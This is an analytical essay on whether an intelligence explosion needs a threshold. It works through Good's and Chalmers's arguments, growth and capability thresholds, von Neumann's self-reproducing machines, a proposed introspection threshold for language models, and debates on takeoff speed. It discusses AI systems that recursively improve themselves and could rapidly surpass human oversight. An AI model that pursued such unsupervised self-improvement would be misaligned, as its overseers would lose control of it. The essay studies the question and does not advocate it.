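# Does the intelligence explosion depend on a threshold? How to test the claim, and the charge that it is a salvation story

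## What the hypothesis says, and four things "threshold" can mean

The intelligence explosion hypothesis holds that machines able to improve machine intelligence could make it grow at an accelerating rate, because each improvement would make them better at improving it further. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For decades afterwards, most of the discussion took place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this academic neglect a shame. By 2026, prominent figures in AI were writing about the idea. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Many other researchers still reject the idea,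 according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Two related terms, "recursive self-improvement" and "singularity", cause confusion. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) applies the term even when people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. In mathematics, a singularity is a finite time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. In popular use it means the predicted upheaval itself. Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity.

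### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences. Spread out into steps, with one reason that Chalmers later supplied, the argument runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. People will build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
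4. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That better machine can design a still better one, and so on. (This is iteration, and Good assumes it.)
6. So there is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Ord points out that step 5 is only implicit in Good's text. Good plainly believed it, because his abstract adds that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, but he gave no argument for it. Without it, steps 1 to 4 establish only one machine better than the first. Even with step 5, the result is a line of ever better machines, and the argument doesn't establish how much better each one is or how long it takes to arrive. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent better than its designer, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so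 on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

Step 4 is weaker than it seems, because Good compares the machine with "any man however clever", a single person, whereas large organisations with elaborate tools design modern computers. A machine could outperform every individual engineer and still fall short of the industry that made it. The word "far" in the definition helps, as does the ease of copying software, but relying on either requires assumptions that Good's three sentences do not contain.

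Good had explained what he meant by an explosion in an earlier paper, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He began there with a less intelligent machine than in 1965, and thought the main problem was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building a machine with the potential of a human baby would mostly be a matter of money, and one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical successor. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science, a standard of speed that his 1965 premises don't include. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against one, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

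### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers set out the argument in premises so that an opponent could see what to deny. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, if it is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He deliberately left the timing loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Good, by contrast, had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

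Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using a capacity it has, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will learn to emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, designers should be able to as well. The second premise rests on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible in this sense, though human reproduction is not. The third premise is Good's argument with its missing step stated, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

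The thesis fills a gap in Good's argument by ruling out the dwindling series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent. If each generation multiplies ability by at least a fixed factor greater than one, the gains compound without limit. At 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He lists three ways it could still fail: intelligence might have an upper limit not far above ours, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might be no better at design. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these, but thinks people or machines are more likely to choose to stop than to be stopped by any of the three.

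The thesis does not imply acceleration in calendar time. A fixed percentage gain per generation is steady compound growth if every generation takes equally long. At three months each, the 49 generations would take about twelve years. To get acceleration, Chalmers adds a separate idea, the speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. If machines do the work of doubling computer speed, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series is over within four years. Chalmers stresses that intelligence and speed are logically independent, so either could explode without the other.

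He also restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is one measurable thing. It requires only that some capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself and that the capacities people care about increase with it. How far they do is an open question. He finds it easier to believe that the capacity to do science would increase this way than that the capacity to be happy would.

His conclusion is about a level, and Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of designers. Critics may read the hypothesis as claiming more. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* takes it to claim that growth in some quantity accelerates and leads to a discontinuity in human history.

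### Four kinds of threshold

Both versions include a starting point, which later writers often call a threshold. They use the word for at least four different things.

A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which the explosion supposedly starts. Good's ultraintelligent machine is the original example. A lower and now more common candidate is an AI system that does AI research as well as human experts.

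A **growth threshold** is the condition under which each gain in capability makes the next gain come faster. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say this condition is met if doubling the input to AI research more than doubles the output, because the next doubling then has more than twice as much to draw on and arrives sooner.

The image behind this predates Good. Turing (1950) compared a mind to an atomic pile. In a small pile, a stray neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough one the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds, he thought, are "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical. His condition is weaker than the modern one. The reaction in a pile just past critical size grows by a steady percentage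 per generation of neutrons, so it sustains itself, but its doubling time doesn't shorten. Showing that AI progress has "gone critical" in Turing's sense therefore doesn't show that it accelerates in the sense that Davidson and colleagues mean.

A **minimum-complexity threshold** is a level of complexity below which a system cannot produce successors better than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote about such a level. More recently, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies self-reference as the formal capacity a system needs for its self-improvements to compound instead of degenerating.

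A **policy threshold** is a line that a company or regulator sets in writing and that triggers duties when crossed. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's own safety rules, set one at the point where AI would compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic acknowledged that the wording could mean either twice the progress in overall AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 made the definition clearer. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing the line commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap.

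The different kinds of threshold are easy to confuse. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once warned that an AI's intelligence could leap upward once it got to "some threshold of criticality". The phrase suggests a capability threshold, a level that the AI reaches, but criticality is about growth.

The slide matters because a system can be past one threshold and short of another. AI systems could match the best human researchers while new ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress would jump when they took over the work and then slow again, a pattern that Davidson and colleagues explicitly allow for. Such systems would have crossed the capability threshold but not the growth threshold. The reverse can also happen. Robots that build robots, and improve the design a little as they go, more than double their output for each doubling of input, yet they need only the skills of a factory's staff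 and suppliers, which are far short of ultraintelligence.

Similarly, a system can be complex enough to improve on itself without its progress accelerating. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, warns that even demonstrated gains in a system's ability to make improvements, over a limited number of generations, do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is even less closely connected to the others. Good coding assistants might cause a lasting, one-time doubling in the pace of progress, which would trigger the company's duties without any feedback loop. And a feedback loop that accelerated from a very slow start could run for years before it produced two years of progress in one.

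The one exception is that if a system keeps producing better successors at a rising rate without human help, it must already have whatever minimum complexity that requires. This doesn't follow if people are helping, because they may be supplying what the machines lack.

### Whether the argument needs a threshold

Whether the argument needs a growth threshold depends on how strong a conclusion one wants. Ord describes a case that needs none. If AI assistance made research run ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year along a curve of the same shape, and he thinks that would bring many of the dangers people fear from an explosion. Davidson and colleagues do not define how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion. As they use the term, one could happen without continuing acceleration, if replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster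 and the pace then held steady.

The stronger claim, that progress feeds on itself and keeps getting faster, requires the growth condition but not the capability threshold. Chalmers notes that the path to superintelligence need not start at the human level, because a much less intelligent system would be enough if it could design a significantly better one, which could do the same in turn. He adds that humans are the clearest case we have of a system able to amplify intelligence like this, and that it is not obvious any lesser system can. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* gives Yudkowsky's definition, which does not refer to any level of ability. Under that definition, an explosion occurs when investing cognitive resources in improving cognition raises the returns on those investments.

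So "human-level AI researcher" is best read as a guess about where the growth condition starts to hold. The reason for the guess is that as long as people do an essential part of the work, the supply of people limits the pace. Once machines do all of it, the supply of researchers can grow with the number and efficiency of the machines. But this is still a guess, and a claim that AI has reached the level of a human expert is not enough to predict what happens next.

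### The gradualist version

A more radical answer is that no threshold lies ahead because the explosion started long ago. Tim Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, argues that Good picked the wrong unit. An explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and people and machines together already form one. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Programmers once wrote machine code by hand, but software now translates high-level languages for them, tidies their programs and finds their errors. In Tyler's account, machines take over one kind of task after another. People will review the machines' code less often as their confidence grows, so human involvement won't end on any particular day.

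When he wrote the essay, machines were not yet expert programmers. Developments since then fit his picture fairly well. Ord lists AI systems that have found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code of new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. These advances came one at a time, and people did the rest of the work.

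In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) present a version of the hypothesis that emphasises institutions. They describe language, then writing, law and bureaucracy as earlier "intelligence explosions", each a new form of social organisation. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to resemble the growth of a city more than the rise of a single mind, and they too think it has already begun. They cite their finding that AI models trained only to reason accurately begin to produce internal debates between different points of view, and that strengthening those debates improves accuracy. This supports the claim that reasoning has a social form, but provides little evidence about rates of growth.

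The gradualists are right that the hypothesis doesn't need Good's sharp starting point, but the main drawback of their view is that it predicts little. Tyler traces the process back through tool use and mate choice to the first brains. A process that has run for hundreds of millions of years, at whatever speed, is compatible with almost anything happening in the next decade, so knowing that it has already begun doesn't help someone decide whether to expect ten years of progress in one. The gradualist view also loses Good's own standard, which was progress faster than anything before in any science.

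A gradual handover also doesn't guarantee a gradual change of pace. Tyler expects no sudden speed-up when people stop being involved, since by then machines will be writing most of the code and progress will already be rapid. But if a project takes people 100 days, and machines take over nine tenths of it and do their share a hundred times faster, the project takes about 11 days, 10 of them human. When machines take over the last tenth at the same speed, it takes one day. The first step makes the project about 9 times faster, and the last makes it about 11 times faster again. If human reviews become less frequent over several years, as Tyler supposes, the gain arrives smoothly and no one can point to a threshold, but most of the acceleration still comes near the end.

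### Three feedback loops

AI can feed back into its own development by more than one route, so talk of a single loop is another source of confusion. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI. In the chip design loop, which they call chip technology, AI takes over the research and design work of semiconductor firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials. The table gives their estimates from March 2025. "Room to grow" is the possible increase in effective compute before reaching physical limits, where effective compute means computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software.

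| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new leading model | About 50% | About 13 factors of ten |
| Chip design | Many months, to fit new technology into factories and build up a stock of chips | About 65% | About 6 more |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 more, and another 9 with solar energy captured in space |

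The percentages are judgements informed by past returns to research, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The slowest loop is the most likely to pass the growth threshold, while the loop that could produce a sudden change has at most a 50% chance of passing it. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software work first, chip design second and chip production last, with the earlier loops still running as the later ones begin. Three explosions are therefore possible: one in software alone, one that also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" one that needs all three loops. A weak software loop would rule out only the software-only explosion.

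Each loop can also have its own growth threshold, so evidence that software research yields diminishing returns does not refute a forecast of acceleration from robot-built factories. An argument that robots can double their own numbers also does not support a forecast of superintelligence within months of the first automated AI researcher.

### What to ask of a threshold claim

Elon Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity" in February 2025. Four months later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we had passed it and that "the takeoff has started". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes both and asks whether AI has crossed that line. The answer depends on which kind of threshold the speaker means. An event horizon is a point of no return, which matches none of the four kinds exactly. Altman could have meant that AI had reached some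 level of ability, or that its progress had begun to feed itself. If he meant the second, we would still need to know which feedback loop he had in mind.

Which evidence counts depends on which threshold is meant. An impressive new model is relevant to a capability threshold but is weak evidence about growth. A single fast year is also weak evidence about growth, since a one-off speed-up or a larger budget would look the same. Testing for a growth threshold requires measuring how much further progress each gain brings, and whether successive gains arrive sooner without ever more people and money from outside.

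Whether capability is accelerating can depend on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Both measures describe the same games, so anyone who claims that capability is accelerating has to name the scale and justify choosing it.

The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on which kind it is. Crossing a policy threshold triggers the duties attached to it. Crossing a capability threshold brings whatever the new systems can do, but it leads to an explosion only if the growth condition also holds. Crossing a growth threshold leads to acceleration until something runs out. The pace depends on whether each round takes three months of training or years of building factories.

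## Whether self-improvement needs a minimum complexity

The idea of a minimum-complexity threshold began with a puzzle about machines that build machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and any machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the product as well as rules for assembling it. Complexity should therefore fall with every generation. Yet plants and animals reproduce without losing complexity, and their distant ancestors were far simpler than they are. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann resolved the conflict by designing, on paper, a machine that makes a complete copy of itself.

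### A machine that builds from a description

He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers. The machine picks up parts and joins them together. It works like this:

1. A constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
2. A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
3. A controller, C, makes A build the machine described, makes B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
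4. Someone writes a description of A, B and C together and inserts it into them. The machine now builds a second A, B and C and gives them a copy of the description, so the offspring can do the same.

The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy. This avoids the infinite regress of a description that has to include a description of itself. The description covers only A, B and C, and the copier duplicates it. Von Neumann pointed out that the design isn't circular either, because A, B and C exist before anyone describes them.

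The same arrangement lets the machine pass on changes. The description can also cover an extra device, F, which the machine builds as a by-product. If a random change in that part of the description turns F into a different device, the machine still reproduces, and all its descendants build the new device. A change in the part that describes A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. If F itself is damaged but the description is intact, the damage disappears in the next generation. The history *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann counted heritable change as part of self-reproduction because a growing crystal would otherwise qualify.

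### The critical size

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann concluded that a machine must exceed a certain level of complexity, which he called a "critical size", to make machines as complex as itself or more so. Machines below that level can make only simpler ones, but above it the process can "become explosive" if properly arranged. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate and said the number would depend on what counted as a part.

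His design supports half of this claim. It shows that a machine can build another as complex as itself and can pass on changes that might add complexity, so decline is not inevitable. It doesn't show that every machine below some size must degenerate. For that he relied on the example of machine tools, and in 1948 he said only that simple machines were "probably" degenerative. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he acknowledged that he could not prove that his assumptions were minimal. He added that efficiency would have to be defined more clearly before anyone could address whether machines could evolve to become more efficient.

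The minimum also varies greatly with what the surroundings provide. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) give one line of Python that outputs its own text and treat it as equivalent to von Neumann's design. One line is enough because the computer and the programming language do everything else, so if the threshold is self-reproduction, software passed it long ago.

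Passing this minimum implies nothing about speed, since the design doesn't fix how long a generation takes. Life was past it more than three billion years ago and consisted of single cells for most of the time since. The changes don't have to be useful either. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be lethal, and none of his three components tests whether a change is good, so any selection has to come from outside. The design also has no particular connection to intelligence, since the constructor follows instructions without understanding them, as a bacterium does.

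Even the claim that complexity can rise depends on how one measures it. A common measure of something's complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a proof by Mahoney that, on this measure, a self-improving program gains very little complexity over n generations, at most an amount proportional to the logarithm of n. This is because the first program and the number n are enough to specify the nth program, and writing down a million takes only about 20 binary digits. Any larger gain has to come from outside, for example from random mutations or new data.

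A program can improve greatly without its shortest description growing much. For example, one that learns chess by playing against itself can go from random moves to championship strength while that description hardly grows. Von Neumann used "complexity" to mean the ability to do difficult things, not the length of a description. His sense is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion, but it has no scale on which to locate a threshold.

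### From reproduction to self-improvement

In 1966 Minsky applied the idea of a threshold to programs that improve themselves. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had devised programs with a "genuine capacity for self-improvement", and that machines would start to show what we call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. He added that it was "hard to say how close we are to this threshold", but that the world would not be the same after we crossed it.

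Minsky's claim goes well beyond von Neumann's. He replaced reproduction with improvement and added speed and intelligence, and the passage contains no argument for any of these steps. The word "genuine" also makes the claim hard to test, because if a program improves itself and nothing dramatic follows, a defender can always reply that its capacity wasn't genuine.

Yudkowsky made the threshold an engineering goal with his "seed AI", a starting program that improves its own ability to make improvements. The minimum would be the smallest such program that works. Yampolskiy compares this minimum to a minimal genome and says that nobody knows its size. If it is very small, a brute-force search through possible programs might find it. He guesses that the program would need roughly human-level intelligence, but doesn't rule out less. But he also thinks human level might not be enough, because people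 have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

He also describes a possible trap, in which a system needs more complexity to improve itself than it can understand, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. The difficulty of understanding itself could even grow faster than the system's intelligence, so that the system loses an ability it once had. If so, a seed AI may not work at any size. But this worry assumes that improvement requires complete understanding, and AI research suggests that it doesn't. Researchers regularly improve neural networks whose inner workings they can't explain, by trying a change and measuring the result.

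Complete access to one's own code isn't enough either. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. It might speed up its own code by 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and not at all after a few more rounds. It can rewrite every part of itself, but it can make only one kind of improvement.

### The introspection threshold

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the most developed version of the claim, an "introspection threshold" for language models. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operation, which need not involve consciousness. They conjecture that self-improvement stalls or accumulates errors below some level of this ability, and can continue without human help at or above it.

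Their formal model uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code. The program they define goes through a loop:

1. It recovers its own source code, x.
2. It simulates x for at most T steps and records what happens. (Without a limit, the simulation might never end.)
3. An evaluator, V, scores the record.
4. A modifier, M, uses the score to write new source code, x′.
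5. The new program runs and repeats the loop.

In symbols, x′ = M(V(f(x))), where f is the simulator. The conjecture is that, within this model, only a system that starts with this architecture can keep modifying itself recursively.

The paper's central equation contains a small error. Read literally, it makes the original program behave exactly like its modified version, so the modification could change nothing except perhaps the speed. This is easy to fix by applying Kleene's theorem to the task of printing the modified version.

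The more serious problems are in the theorems. According to one, a program with this architecture can reach any source code in a finite number of steps. In the proof, the program goes through all possible texts in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts everything, until it reaches the target. For a target of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, this takes more than 10³⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. So the theorem doesn't help predict whether a real system will improve.

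Another theorem, meant to show that the architecture is necessary, states that a finite system able to make any edit to itself must contain a complete description of itself, unless something outside it supplies its code. The proof considers an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the system has to write out its entire source code, so it must have a way of producing a complete description. But this assumes that the system writes a whole new version each time. A system that edits in place could change one line without writing out the rest.

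The condition about outside supply is also unrealistic. An AI agent on an ordinary computer may be able to open the files that hold its code. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a system needs no built-in self-description, but they don't count it as autonomous. Whether or not it counts as autonomous, an explosion could go just as fast with the code on a disk. Zhang and colleagues also place random mutation below the threshold, because the system doesn't compute the changes itself. But von Neumann's machine acquires new traits through random mutation, which also supplied the variation from which evolution produced people.

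A system would gain only so much by crossing the threshold, because a further theorem shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Even with perfect knowledge of its own code, the system would have to try changes out, and its tests would sometimes give the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues review other researchers' experiments on real models. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some inside knowledge. Another group looked for this kind of advantage in 21 models and didn't find it. When models criticised and revised their own answers, the answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often made them worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection",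 a patchy and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

None of this shows a threshold. To find one, researchers would have to vary the degree of introspection and see whether self-improvement lasts longer, and the review describes no experiment that did. The stalling could have other causes, such as the gradual loss of variety in models that train on their own output, which the paper discusses. The findings on self-revision also date from 2023 and 2024 and come from much weaker models than those of late 2026.

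### What improves, and who drives it

*What Improves, Who Drives It* separates two questions that people often conflate when they argue about whether a system "improves itself": what changes, and where the feedback comes from. The change may affect only the answer to the current task, or it may last. A lasting change may be to the model's weights, the scaffold of tools, memory and workflows around the model, the environment of tasks in which the system practises, or the improver, which is the procedure that proposes, tests and accepts changes. New training data generally takes effect through the weights. As sources of feedback, the roadmap lists people, automatic checks such as software tests, AI judges, and feedback methods that themselves change with experience.

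A system can therefore rewrite its own improver and still depend on an outside test of what counts as better. MetaRSI-v1, a recent system for automated AI research, for example, changes its weights, scaffold and improver based on automatic checks. Its developers compared a revised improver with the old one, using the same starting system and equal budgets. The system gained 7.2 points in the next round with the revised improver and 4.9 with the old one. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7.

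So the revised improver was better at improving, at least in this setting, although the gains per round shrank in both cases and the budgets excluded the resources used for the revision. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that any current language model has complete introspection. A system with outside checks seems able to improve for a few rounds without it, even if their conjecture about unaided, lasting improvement is right.

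### Telling a minimum from a gradual rise

Gradual progress can look like a threshold. Suppose a project succeeds only if an AI system gets 20 steps in a row right. The system finishes 12 percent of its projects if it is 90 percent reliable per step, and 82 percent if it is 99 percent reliable. Someone who counted only finished projects would think the ability had arrived suddenly, though reliability per step had risen gradually by nine percentage points.

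A real threshold can also be hard to see. If each generation of machines is 2 percent less capable than the one before, about 13 percent of the original ability is left after 100 generations. If each is 2 percent more capable, ability grows about sevenfold. The threshold von Neumann was looking for is at zero change per generation. But a researcher who compared only parents with their immediate offspring would see the change per generation rise smoothly from −2 to +2 percent, with nothing special at zero.

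A better experiment would let systems of increasing ability each build successors for many generations, without human repairs and with a scoring test that the systems can't alter. The weaker systems would get extra attempts. If the capacity for self-improvement rises gradually with ability, extra attempts will make up for a low success rate. A system whose changes help only 1 percent of the time will almost certainly find a helpful one in 1,000 tries, as long as the test can identify it. If there is a minimum, systems below it will level off or decline however many attempts they get.

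The source of feedback affects where such a minimum could lie. With a reliable outside test, researchers can discard every successor that is worse than its parent, so a line of machines may stall but won't degenerate. Von Neumann's machines had no such test. A degenerative threshold is therefore a more serious possibility for systems that judge their own changes, and an experiment should include some. To test the introspection threshold, researchers could vary how much of its own code and weights an agent can inspect while keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the effect would be sharp or gradual.

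These experiments would need many runs. The developers of AIDE², another system that rewrites research agents, compared an agent it had discovered with their original improver, using three runs of 50 steps for each. The final scores were about 0.780 and 0.782, a result that *What Improves, Who Drives It* rightly calls inconclusive. With so few runs, chance could hide a difference of one or two percent per generation, which is enough to make the difference between growth and decline over 100 generations.

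## Past jumps as evidence: human origins, farming and industry

Until someone runs experiments like these, the case for a threshold in AI rests largely on history, most often the history of our own species. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, and their brains have the same parts, yet only humans have built nuclear weapons and gone to the moon. If a modest change to an ape's brain made that much difference, a modest change to an AI system might too.

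### The argument from human origins

Yudkowsky has defended this argument since 2008, when he suggested in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that one improvement in our ancestors led to another. He guessed that apes that were better at modelling each other became better at modelling themselves, that this made language possible, and that language led to politics, which rewarded quick wits. He argued that constant selection pressure could still produce what looks like a jump, and that the sequence never began in chimpanzees.

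Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the fullest version, which runs roughly like this:

1. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and looks like a larger copy of it. Whatever else changed, the gain in ability didn't take a hundred times as much brain.
2. The change took only a few hundred thousand generations.
3. Natural selection is a poor designer. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has only a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, and it needs about 875 generations to do so.
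4. The work didn't get harder along the way. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million years to get from there to us.
5. So small changes in design can bring large gains in intelligence, and engineers, who can plan ahead, should find them more easily than evolution did.

Yudkowsky argues for an explosion by adding a feedback loop. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains from outside, but an AI that designed itself would improve faster as it became more capable. He therefore expects a self-improving system either to stall or to take off, with few cases in between.

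Our ancestors never redesigned their own brains, so the history of human origins doesn't contain the self-improvement loop that the intelligence explosion argument adds. Human origins are at most an example of a capability threshold. All we can learn from them about growth is whether each improvement was harder to achieve than the one before.

Yudkowsky argues that better mental "software" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable to our ancestors. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 percent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, our ancestors' brains kept growing. He admits that this is weak evidence of how much more valuable the tissue became. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that the pressure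 for bigger brains had faded late in human evolution.

His reading of the fossils is less secure. As he acknowledges, anyone can choose three fossils whose dates give the desired intervals. Nobody knows how much cognitive improvement separates each pair. He relies instead on a graph of brain size over time, which looks straight or curves slightly upward, and on the general impression left by preserved tools, campfires and throat shapes. Selection for intelligence probably intensified over the period, which could produce an upward curve even if improvements weren't getting easier. The record is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but it is too sparse to locate a threshold.

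### How a smooth change can have an abrupt effect

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use nuclear fission to explain why a small change in design could matter so much. The comparison appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Adding uranium to a pile raises k smoothly, and nothing special happens to any single neutron as k passes 1, but the chain reaction in the pile starts to grow instead of dying out.

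Suppose an outside source adds 100 neutrons to a pile in every generation. If k is 0.99, the number of neutrons rises until losses match the supply, then stays at 100/(1 − 0.99), or 10,000. If k is 1.01, the number never levels off. After 1,000 generations it is about 210 million and still growing by 1 percent per generation.

The same formula shows that there is some warning before the threshold. The pile levels off at 1,000 neutrons when k is 0.9, at 10,000 when it is 0.99 and at 100,000 when it is 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team saw this pattern in Chicago on December 2, 1942, when they started the first self-sustaining reaction by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and levelled off. After the last pull it kept rising, as Fermi had predicted, and doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

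The neutron multiplication factor, k, in Fermi's pile was only 1.0006, so the reaction rate took about 1,150 generations to double. This took two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached a k of 1.0006 on their own, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether growth sustains itself depends on k, but its speed also depends on the generation time.

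Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy. Fission repeats the same event, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* pointed out that Fermi could predict from theory that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers, while Yudkowsky had no comparable theory for AI. The 2025 version still lacks one, and in it he and Soares say that we don't know where the thresholds are or how close AI is to them.

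Fission shows that smooth inputs can have abrupt effects, but it isn't evidence that AI development has a multiplication factor like fission's k, or that the factor is near 1. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their main case on fission. Their argument that superintelligence would be fatal requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses us, at whatever speed. They see thresholds as a reason to act early.

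### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known reply comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. His 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* made him the leading defender of gradual progress, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He points out that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Those abilities stayed close to zero because they did little for a chimpanzee's survival. Once they began to help, evolution improved them quickly, which looks like a jump. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. They would notice and develop a weak version of any valuable ability, so progress in AI should be smoother.

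Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argued that it assumes both that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at culture and that AI developers won't overlook equally simple changes. He gave the first assumption a 50 percent chance and the second 30 percent, and stressed that these were rough guesses.

His doubt about chimpanzees comes partly from simulations of how skills pass from one animal to the next. If each attempt at copying a skill succeeds with probability p, the skill passes through a chain of about 1/(1 − p) animals before it is lost. That is 10 animals at 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. The same formula applies to a pile just below criticality. Culture might therefore be nearly useless to a species until its other mental skills are good, and then quickly become valuable. In that case,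 the jump would be abrupt because of how copying works, not because of what evolution selected for. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species whose copying gradually improved would pick up fishing long before house-building, and the jump would be more spread out.

Ngo thought it slightly more likely (45 percent against 40) that evolution had missed an opportunity. Language is no use to a lone speaker, and listeners have to worry about lies, so natural selection may have had trouble getting it started even though it would have been useful in the long run. He gave the remaining 15 percent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve easily.

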